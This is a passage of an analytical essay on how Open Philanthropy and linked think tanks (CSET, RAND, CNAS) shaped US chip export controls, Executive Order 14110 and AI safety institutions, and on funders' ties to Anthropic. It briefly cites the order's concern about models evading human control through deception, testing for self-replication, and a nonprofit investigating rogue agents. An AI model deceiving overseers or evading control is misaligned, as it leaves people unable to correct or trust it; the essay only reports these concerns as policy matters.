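People worried about losing control of AI had their own reason to favor chip controls. Ideas behind new models spread through papers and employees, and thieves can copy model weights, but training the next model requires a very large number of physical chips. Only a few companies make those chips, and governments can count them, so limiting sales limits how many organizations can build the most dangerous systems. The Washington Examiner reports another reason common among effective altruists, the belief that China concentrates on military uses of AI and lacks guardrails on research.

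Officials worried about China did not need arguments about AI risk to support the rule. They saw the chips as parts for weapons and considered an American lead valuable in itself. They and the people concerned about AI risk could both support the rule without either group persuading the other.

The alliance holds only while the two goals require the same thing. People who fear loss of control should want American developers to use their lead to be careful, but the October 2022 rule does not require this. Tracking the location of exported chips suits both groups better, because it catches smugglers and could one day help countries verify an agreement on AI. *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote, had included continuing checks on data center chips among its examples of credible promises.

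### The race objection

A rule openly meant to limit a rival's ability to develop AI looks like an example of the preoccupation with superiority that Open Philanthropy criticized in 2019. If Chinese leaders conclude that Washington considers AI decisive and intends to keep them from developing it, they have good reason to spend more, stockpile chips and work faster. In July 2026, Congress moved to write three more chip measures into law. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, and Chow (2026) described Congress's move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

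Supporters of the controls reply that China was already racing. Before the rule, it had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Khan and Flynn had reported its plan to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. A country with fewer chips also races more slowly, whatever its intentions. This reply seems right, but it answers only the claim that the controls started the race. Whether they make the race more dangerous depends mainly on what the leader does with its advantage. The controls improve safety if American companies use the extra time for testing, but they change little except who is ahead if those companies compete with each other just as hard. CSET's papers on chips did not address this question, although it was close to the reason the center was founded.

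### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Khan's advice to control only what China could not make was partly a response to this objection. A report on the website The Republic of Agora (2024) found that Chinese companies respond to controls either by "designing out" American products, which means finding other suppliers, or by "designing around" them, which means inventing alternative technologies. Both responses divert sales and research money to other countries. Another report on the site (The Republic of Agora, 2024) argued that broad unilateral limits on American toolmakers had "turbocharged" these efforts because Chinese buyers stopped trusting any American supplier.

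*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares China's weakness in chipmaking machines with its success in electric cars. Tesla opened its Shanghai factory without facing export controls, and Chinese suppliers now provide over 95 percent of its parts. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the machines being far harder to make, rather than to export controls. The comparison suggests that China would have tried to copy the machines even if it had been able to buy more of them. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), goes further and credits the equipment controls with significantly setting back Chinese AI chips.

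The objection is stronger against limits on chips than on chipmaking machines. A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip can buy an inferior Chinese one, and the purchase pays for the next version. A factory that cannot buy an ASML machine may have no substitute. Khan and Flynn drew the same distinction when they recommended selling chips to China, so CSET's work provides one of the better arguments against the 2022 rule's limits on chips.

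### Lost sales

Khan and Flynn thought that toolmakers would lose little in the long run, because if China built fewer factories, other countries would build more to meet the same demand for chips and would buy the same machines. ASML's chief executive had made a similar point about finding other customers. The argument does not apply to chip designers such as Nvidia, whose customers in China cannot simply move elsewhere.

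ASML expects China to supply about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, though it has told investors to expect nothing from the country. Opponents of further limits argue that the limits would damage the industry whose lead they are supposed to protect. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026) makes this argument about the chip measures in the annual defense bill.

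Nvidia, Qualcomm and the chip industry's trade association were among CNAS's donors, but in April 2026 CNAS (2026) argued for a bill to tighten limits on chipmaking machines and called the diplomatic cost of forcing allies to comply "real but justified". This shows some willingness to annoy the industry. It does not fully test CNAS's independence from Nvidia, which sells chips and would lose nothing if a Chinese competitor could not buy the machines.

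### From the GAIN AI Act to December 2026

The 2022 rule reversed nearly 30 years of trade policy, but according to CSIS (2025) it missed some of its goals. Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and Commerce judged them "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Commerce widened the controls in October 2023 and issued major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration later rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". This was probably the January 2025 rule, since limits on chip sales to China remained.

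The Trump administration then changed policy repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It went on to license the stronger H200 case by case. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Combining strict limits on machines with licensed chip sales is in some ways closer to Khan's 2021 advice than the Biden rule was, although the H200 is much more powerful than any chip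 Khan could have had in mind.

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones, showed where the alliance between the two groups might split. The priority suits people who want American companies to win, but it does less for people who fear that those companies are already moving too fast, because it would speed them up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubted the bill's premise, saying that American companies were not short of chips at the time. David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, urged senators to remove the measure from the defense bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and Congress dropped it.

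The bill's defeat is some evidence that philanthropic influence has limits. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and Open Philanthropy's grantees had worked on chip controls for five years, but one company, Nvidia, still prevailed with the White House's support. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

In July 2026 Banks got a new measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In September Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls around the time of his meeting with Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Reports then appeared about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials reportedly suspect her of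 ties to Chinese intelligence, and Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. In November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress for limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main question was why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, signaled his support for the chip bills the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last that congressional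 leaders needed to attach three measures to the defense bill.

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.
- **The Chip Security Act** would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips that leave the country.
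- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

The MATCH Act is the closest to CSET's original plan because both emphasize chipmaking machines and allied controls, though the act relies more on pressure than Khan did. In 2021, Khan also listed controls on large cloud computing purchases as an option. The ban on Blackwell sales conflicts with Khan's approach because it would shut out civilian buyers whom Khan wanted to keep dependent on American chips.

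The smuggling reports and the Huang affair explain the timing of these bills better than any grant does. Philanthropic money may have helped get detailed proposals ready for when Congress wanted them, which Open Philanthropy said in 2019 was the purpose of its funding. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed the final defense bill, but it had passed one every year for more than half a century.

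## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

RAND acknowledges that it contributed to Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. RAND and its critics disagree about how much of the order RAND wrote.

### RAND's account and Politico's

Days before Biden signed the order, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it, according to a letter to him from Senator Ted Cruz dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz relied on a December 2023 Politico report. According to his summary, a senior information scientist at RAND and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on the safety and security of AI. A RAND spokesperson described the work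 as initial recommendations for some provisions.

In 2025, a RAND spokesperson gave a slightly different account in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it.

These accounts mostly fit together. Initial recommendations can be written drafts, and Matheny could have been speaking for RAND about work he left to his staff. RAND did not deny in either statement, as reported, that its staff wrote drafts. But the phrase "initial recommendations" seems to play down help that Matheny had described as drafting.

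The senior information scientist was almost certainly Jeff Alstott, who held that title and directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Open Philanthropy's gifts supported. He had recently worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so the White House was asking a former colleague for help. Before that, he worked at IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Matheny once ran.

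Nearly all the evidence about RAND concerns section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which fills about nine of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. The rest covers subjects such as workers' rights, discrimination and privacy, and includes a part on visas that addresses the same issues as CSET's 2019 reports on foreign talent.

### What RAND told Congress in 2023

RAND's public advice that year is easier to examine than its drafts. On March 8, a month before Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told a Senate committee that private companies were developing AI largely outside the national security system and faster than government could adapt. On April 19, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told another committee that he worried about new cyberweapons and bioweapons without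 reliable defenses. He thought the most likely scenario was that someone would steal the models from the United States or build them with American technology. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that he also included disinformation campaigns among the "grave risks".

Matheny's worries that spring were about misuse, often with a rival state in the background. In June he also raised accidents, telling the House Science Committee that a major accident or misuse "could dissolve our lead", just as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He said safety could help American AI companies sell their products, as it had helped the early aviation and drug industries. His argument that accidents would cost the country its superiority is much easier to make to people who want to stay ahead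 than Danzig's warning in *Technology Roulette* that the pursuit of superiority would cause accidents.

He recommended that companies report very large computing clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations." An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. He also wanted cloud companies with federal contracts to check customers' identities before letting them train large models, and developers to test large models before release. The research he proposed included work on AI agents that would follow a set of values in all situations, which is close to Karnofsky's concern about systems that pursue the wrong goal.

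Alstott went further on September 19, six weeks before the order, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned of "progressively more general intelligence" and said that AI could hasten the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons. He also asserted that existing models could already help people plan a biological attack that would cause a pandemic. His written testimony was more confident than RAND's evidence justified. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked him about the claim, he replied that RAND was still working out how large the risk was and had not finished its experiment comparing teams with and without AI. The finished study, published four months later, found no significant difference between the two groups' plans.

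Dewey Murdick of CSET also testified that day, so two of the three witnesses came from organizations that Open Philanthropy supported. They disagreed about biology. Murdick told the senators that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low", so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably mattered more than chatbots, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The June panel had been more varied. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, argued that openly shared models make AI safer, and the investor Shahin Farshchi warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were entrenching their dominance.

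The senators were already alarmed about AI. In her opening statement, Hassan said that Congress had neglected catastrophic risks and should eventually restrict all AI hardware to running fundamentally safe systems, a more drastic step than anything on Alstott's list. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that for him "the frightening side has the edge".

### Who had to report, and why

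Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department was to require companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, to give the government three kinds of information:

- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
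- who held the model weights and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters were subject to its reporting requirements, and to update the criteria regularly. Until Commerce defined them, the requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also applied to clusters whose machines were in one data center, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

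A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, although real training runs never achieve the theoretical speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second in training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. Alstott had suggested 10,000 advanced chips as an example. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly four months to reach 10^26 operations.

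Counting operations is useful because a company knows the number before it starts training but can learn a model's abilities only by testing it. However, the count is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers can then build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Alstott listed more efficient algorithms among the causes of rapid progress. The threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower, was an early attempt to catch dangerous systems that need little computing.

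The definition of a dual-use foundation model dealt with danger more directly. Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and suited many purposes. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

1. making it substantially easier for people without expertise to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
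2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold, since a thief or a clever user might remove them.

The examples about weapons and cyberattacks describe misuse. Evasion of human control is the closest the order came to the accident that most worried Karnofsky, although the wording could also describe a person using a model to hide something from the authorities. The same concern appears in the list of test results that companies had to report, which covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over "real or virtual events" and a model's ability to replicate itself. Most of section 4 is about people doing harm with AI, including nearly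 two pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Section 4 of the order contains almost nothing on structural risk. Alstott had told the senators that developers were "racing" to build more advanced systems, but none of his recommendations would have slowed the race. The order's general principles do promise cooperation on safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

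Alstott's recommendations do not mention the evasion of human control either. If RAND supplied that phrase, it did so through the unpublished drafts, but an official or a company could as easily have supplied it.

### Alstott's six recommendations and section 4

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The table compares them with section 4.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did | Match |
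|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report clusters, at a higher threshold; cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who train large models; no security standard | Good on reporting, partial otherwise |
| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft | Developers must tell the government how they protect them; same threshold | Partial |
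| Independent assessors review the most advanced models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report their own test results; a federal agency writes testing guidelines; nobody approves a release | Weak |
| A safe harbor lets companies and government share safety problems | No equivalent | None |
| Companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines that make them, must know their customers | A voluntary framework includes customer screening; researchers with federal money must buy from sellers that follow it | Close |
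| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework includes screening, with no set length | Close |

Section 4 of the order covers the subjects of five of Alstott's six recommendations but adopts none of them in full. Alstott mostly asked the government to require precautions, while the order mostly asked companies to describe the precautions they had chosen. The largest gap is on the third recommendation, a licensing system that Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the government can refuse permission. This gap may be weak evidence of what officials thought of the idea, because a president cannot create such a system without powers from Congress.

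The best evidence of RAND's influence is the figure of 10^26, which appears in Matheny's testimony, in Alstott's and in the order. But a round number just above the largest existing models was an obvious choice, and Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet made. The similarities on gene synthesis are weaker evidence than they look, because Murdick also gave DNA screening high priority and the order refers to existing government guidance on it.

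The comparison also cannot show which text came first. The order was probably well advanced when Alstott testified, six weeks before Biden signed it, so he may have been telling the senators about ideas that RAND and the White House had already discussed. His written testimony does not mention any work on an executive order. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final order would be a far better way to answer the question.

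### Other claims in Cruz's letter

Cruz wrongly described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its money, and neither company controls it. Open Philanthropy had itself funded OpenAI, with a $30 million grant in 2017. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, a financial connection that Cruz could have asked about instead.

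Several of Cruz's other claims are correct. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for technology work in 2023. Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic and on the board of the Horizon Institute, which places fellows at think tanks including RAND. The Horizon link matters more than Cruz suggested, because Matheny both helped oversee the program that supplies AI staff to Washington and ran one of the organizations that host them.

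Cruz's other example was Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND who had served on OpenAI's board. The board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and she and Helen Toner left it after he returned days later. McCauley is therefore a poor example of OpenAI's influence over RAND.

Cruz overstated what the order required. He wrote that it let officials monitor every company "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but the reporting requirement covered only potential dual-use foundation models, and the interim thresholds excluded nearly every company. He also called section 4 a plan to control speech. The part on AI-generated content asked the Commerce Department to study ways of labeling and detecting it, and called for guidance on labeling the government's own material. It did not require anyone to remove content. Cruz also cited RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security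 for disinformation research as evidence, but taxpayers funded those contracts, so they are not evidence about philanthropic funding.

His complaint that the order protected powerful companies deserves more attention. But the reporting rule applied first to the companies that trained the largest models, and smaller developers had nothing to report until they caught up. The complaint would have fit Alstott's third recommendation much better, because a mandatory review before release can delay a small company for months, but that recommendation was not in Section 4.

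Cruz gave RAND until September 27, 2024 to answer five requests, summarized in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He first asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail, then asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised officials about it. The requests were reasonable, and full answers would settle most of the dispute.

### The House Science Committee's letter

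Nine months before Cruz wrote, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, had raised a narrower concern without his partisan tone. They wrote on December 14, 2023, to Laurie Locascio, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The executive order had asked NIST, which sets technical standards, to write guidelines for testing AI. NIST was also setting up an AI Safety Institute that would pay outside organizations for research. A press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), credits the executive order with creating the institute, although section 4 of the order does not mention one.

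The members objected to awards made without open competition. In a field as small as AI safety, an agency that chooses recipients privately is likely to choose people it already knows, who often know each other. The members asked NIST to award the money transparently and to brief them on how it would choose recipients. They also criticized the research, writing that findings in the field "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. Researchers did not agree on the field's scope or even its definitions. The members thought good tests for successive generations of models could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush.

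According to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, the House members wanted NIST to avoid funding research that does little to reduce risk, tests that do not measure what they are supposed to measure, or work that companies keep secret.

The letter cites a RAND study, although its complaint concerned a whole field. The criticism was partly fair to RAND at the time, because its study of chatbots and biological attacks did not yet have a comparison group. The final version added one, which was the kind of correction the members said was missing.

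Their letter challenges Open Philanthropy's approach more seriously than Cruz's does. The signers supported NIST's work on trustworthy AI and did not accuse anyone of corruption, but they thought the research behind the policy was too thin. Open Philanthropy had admitted much the same in 2019, when it called the risks of advanced AI "speculative and poorly understood", but by 2023 its grantees were helping to turn concerns about those risks into federal requirements.

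NIST went ahead with the institute. In April 2024 it named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. Conservative critics took this as proof that effective altruists had captured the agency, and The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) called him a leader of the movement. An appropriations bill provided up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to Fortune (2026). NIST also reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every leading developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. The House members had warned about such secrecy.

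### A think tank's ordinary work, or a donor's agenda

RAND's defense is that its researchers did what think tanks do and helped officials who asked. The government also needed the help. Gregory Allen, who had helped run the Pentagon's AI center, told the same Senate subcommittee that the government had a "dramatic shortage of AI talent" on these issues. Trade associations and companies also send officials draft language, usually to protect a product. RAND gave its views on large computing clusters in two public testimonies. The White House was free to reject RAND's advice and, judging by the table, rejected or softened a good deal of it.

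The critics' argument rests mainly on who paid for RAND's advice. Unlike the parts of RAND that work on commission, Alstott's center relied heavily on gifts, so donors probably paid for at least some of the time its staff spent on the order. Open Philanthropy could influence the order without suggesting any of its text, because it had helped pay for a team that already worked on these subjects when the White House sought advice. People who worried more about biased hiring software had no equivalent team at RAND. Ten days before the order, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several new and well-funded groups, most linked to effective altruism, were trying to influence how lawmakers regulated AI.

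Matheny had described something like this approach years earlier. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, he said there was "low-hanging fruit" in government positions and that even fairly junior staff could have incredible influence. He added that experts at contractors and think tanks could influence the government from outside. Fox News quotes an unnamed former Defense Department official who considers this a plan to "infiltrate" the government. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND looks at AI.

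The talk partly supports the critics, because it shows that Matheny deliberately wanted people with his outlook in and around government. But he wanted this two years before Open Philanthropy created CSET and six years before its first gift to RAND, so the money did not give him the idea. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy's priorities did enter the order through RAND, but chiefly because the funder backed someone who already shared them and gave him the means to hire others.

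RAND's influence was strongest on the choice of subjects. Section 4 covers frontier models, stolen weights and engineered pathogens in detail, partly because RAND had people who could write about them in detail. The order also has separate sections on workers, civil rights and privacy, but those had to rely on other experts. RAND has not published what it sent to the White House. Doing so would let outsiders see how far the drafts shaped section 4, and RAND could do it with little risk, since the administration that received them has left office and the order is no longer in force.

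### Repeal, and what came back

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the federal requirement to report training runs and computing clusters. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

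Some work required by section 4 was finished before the repeal, including a report on models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting such models and advised the government to keep gathering it. Critics had suspected that the order would lead to limits on open models, so the finding is some evidence that officials did not follow the wishes of those most worried about AI.

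NIST's institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, along with $55 million for NIST's other research and measurement work on AI. The conservative America First Policy Institute argued that the center was still underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad, although conservatives had attacked the institute two years earlier. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models kept the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

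On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order with some of the same tasks. It asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for 30 days before release, but they may refuse. An earlier outline had set the period at 90 days, and the final text expressly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A classified test of cyberattack and defense abilities, rather than a count of operations, will determine which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. However, a national security memorandum issued three days after the order said that the AI systems the government adopts should be "steerable, and controllable".

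The administration has not always kept to voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service notes that it required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model with strong cyber capabilities. Biden's order gave no agency explicit power to do that. The suspension resembles the part of Alstott's advice that Biden left out, which was to hold back a model until someone has dealt with its dangers.

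Trump's officials had no wish to follow RAND's donors. In September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Later that month it announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Officials this hostile to the movement still wanted to see powerful models before release, which suggests that this part of the 2023 order did not depend on philanthropy. The worry about systems that evade human control has much less support in the 2026 order and may have depended on philanthropy more.

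## The funder's shares in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz was one of the first investors in Anthropic. Critics often cite this investment because it suggests a financial motive for grants that Open Philanthropy says it makes out of concern about the dangers of AI.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, which Jaan Tallinn led and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt joined. Tallinn has also funded AI policy work at RAND, Schmidt at CSET, and Moskovitz at both.

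### What the stake is worth

Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, the stake had grown to about $500 million, and Moskovitz wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine 2026) reproduces part of a November 2026 *New York Times* article that gives the stake's value only as "billions". The couple's spokesman told the *Times* that they had given up the shares so as not to profit personally from selling them, but declined to name the nonprofit.

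Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation owned a stake worth more than $7.7 billion, but showed no document to support either the owner or the amount. The amount is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when $500 million would have bought about 0.8 percent of the company. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion and then slipped closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan. At $1 trillion, a 0.8 percent stake would be worth about $8 billion.

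That estimate is rough. Anthropic has issued many new shares since early 2025, which shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own, and the nonprofit may have sold some of its shares. But if the $500 million figure relied on an older valuation of the company, the couple owned more than 0.8 percent. The evidence is only good enough to put the value in the billions of dollars.

### What the listing could mean for grants

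If the nonprofit had $8 billion in shares and gave away a tenth of their value each year, it would give $800 million a year, more than seven times what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in total. Not all of it would go to AI, since half of the $2 billion Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

Shares held by others could matter much more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had a combined $370 billion or so for philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Giving away a tenth of that each year would be $37 billion. Berger, of Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion a year, which he says is less than a tenth of all American giving.

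Much of this money may never arrive. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but that many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026), and its value depends on the share price. Donations of legitimately earned shares should be safer than the grants from FTX's founder, some of which grantees had to return after the exchange collapsed.

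Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its own shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Anthropic says the fund will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving, but may make large donations to nonprofits. A think tank's report on AI policy is not usually lobbying in the legal sense, so this restriction would probably allow grants to CSET or RAND.

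Until now, Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune from Facebook has paid for most of this work. If Anthropic's founders and staff replace them as the main donors, think tanks that advise the government on AI companies will get part of their funding from the owners of one of those companies. TNW adds that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for independent testing of AI.

### People with roles on both sides

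Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies began in 2017, when it gave OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the OpenAI board in 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, became Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky now works for Anthropic too, as Fortune (2025) reported soon after he was hired.

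Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, served on Anthropic's board until May 2024. He stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. The company credited him with helping it through its "first phase of growth", so he was probably a director when he recommended the first gifts to RAND in 2023.

| Person | Role with the funder or a grantee | Role at an AI company |
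|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor, with Cari Tuna | Anthropic investor and nonvoting board observer |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | OpenAI director, 2017–2021; Anthropic employee |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Recommended grants to CSET and RAND | Anthropic director until 2024 |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy analyst, then CSET | OpenAI director, 2021–2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of CSET, then of RAND | Anthropic trustee in 2023 |
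| Richard Fontaine | Head of CNAS | Anthropic trustee from 2025 |

Muehlhauser's position was the most awkward. As a director of Anthropic he had a legal duty to the company, and he was also advising a foundation on gifts to RAND, which was helping the White House write rules for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he favored the company, and RAND's recommendations would have added to its costs. But as the table shows, few people were involved, and critics are largely right to describe them as one community.

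### Matheny's seat on the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of five people who own no stake in the company but can choose some of its directors. Under the original plan, they would choose a majority within four years. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees must ensure that the company balances its stockholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Matheny and Paul Christiano, later of the federal AI Safety Institute.

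In his September 2024 letter, Cruz told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of the trust. Matheny had already stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic page quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. A footnote in Cruz's letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cites Anthropic's announcement of September 19, 2023, which lists only the initial trustees. This may explain the mistake.

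The correct dates support Cruz's case better than his mistaken account does. On the day of that announcement, Jeff Alstott of RAND was recommending to a Senate subcommittee that the government regulate developers of large models. Six weeks later, Biden signed the executive order, which RAND staff had helped draft. While his staff advised on the order, Matheny was a trustee of one of the few companies its reporting rule was likely to cover. He owned no shares, so he did not stand to make money, and RAND says he had no role in crafting the order. But the reason he gave for leaving in December applied just as much in September.

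Fontaine, the head of CNAS, joined the trust in 2025, which raises the same difficulty. Anthropic has urged the Trump administration to keep controls on chip exports, and CNAS has argued for tighter limits on the machines that make chips. CNAS supported controls before he was appointed. Even so, if the head of RAND had to choose between the two roles, the head of CNAS arguably should too.

### The regulatory-capture argument

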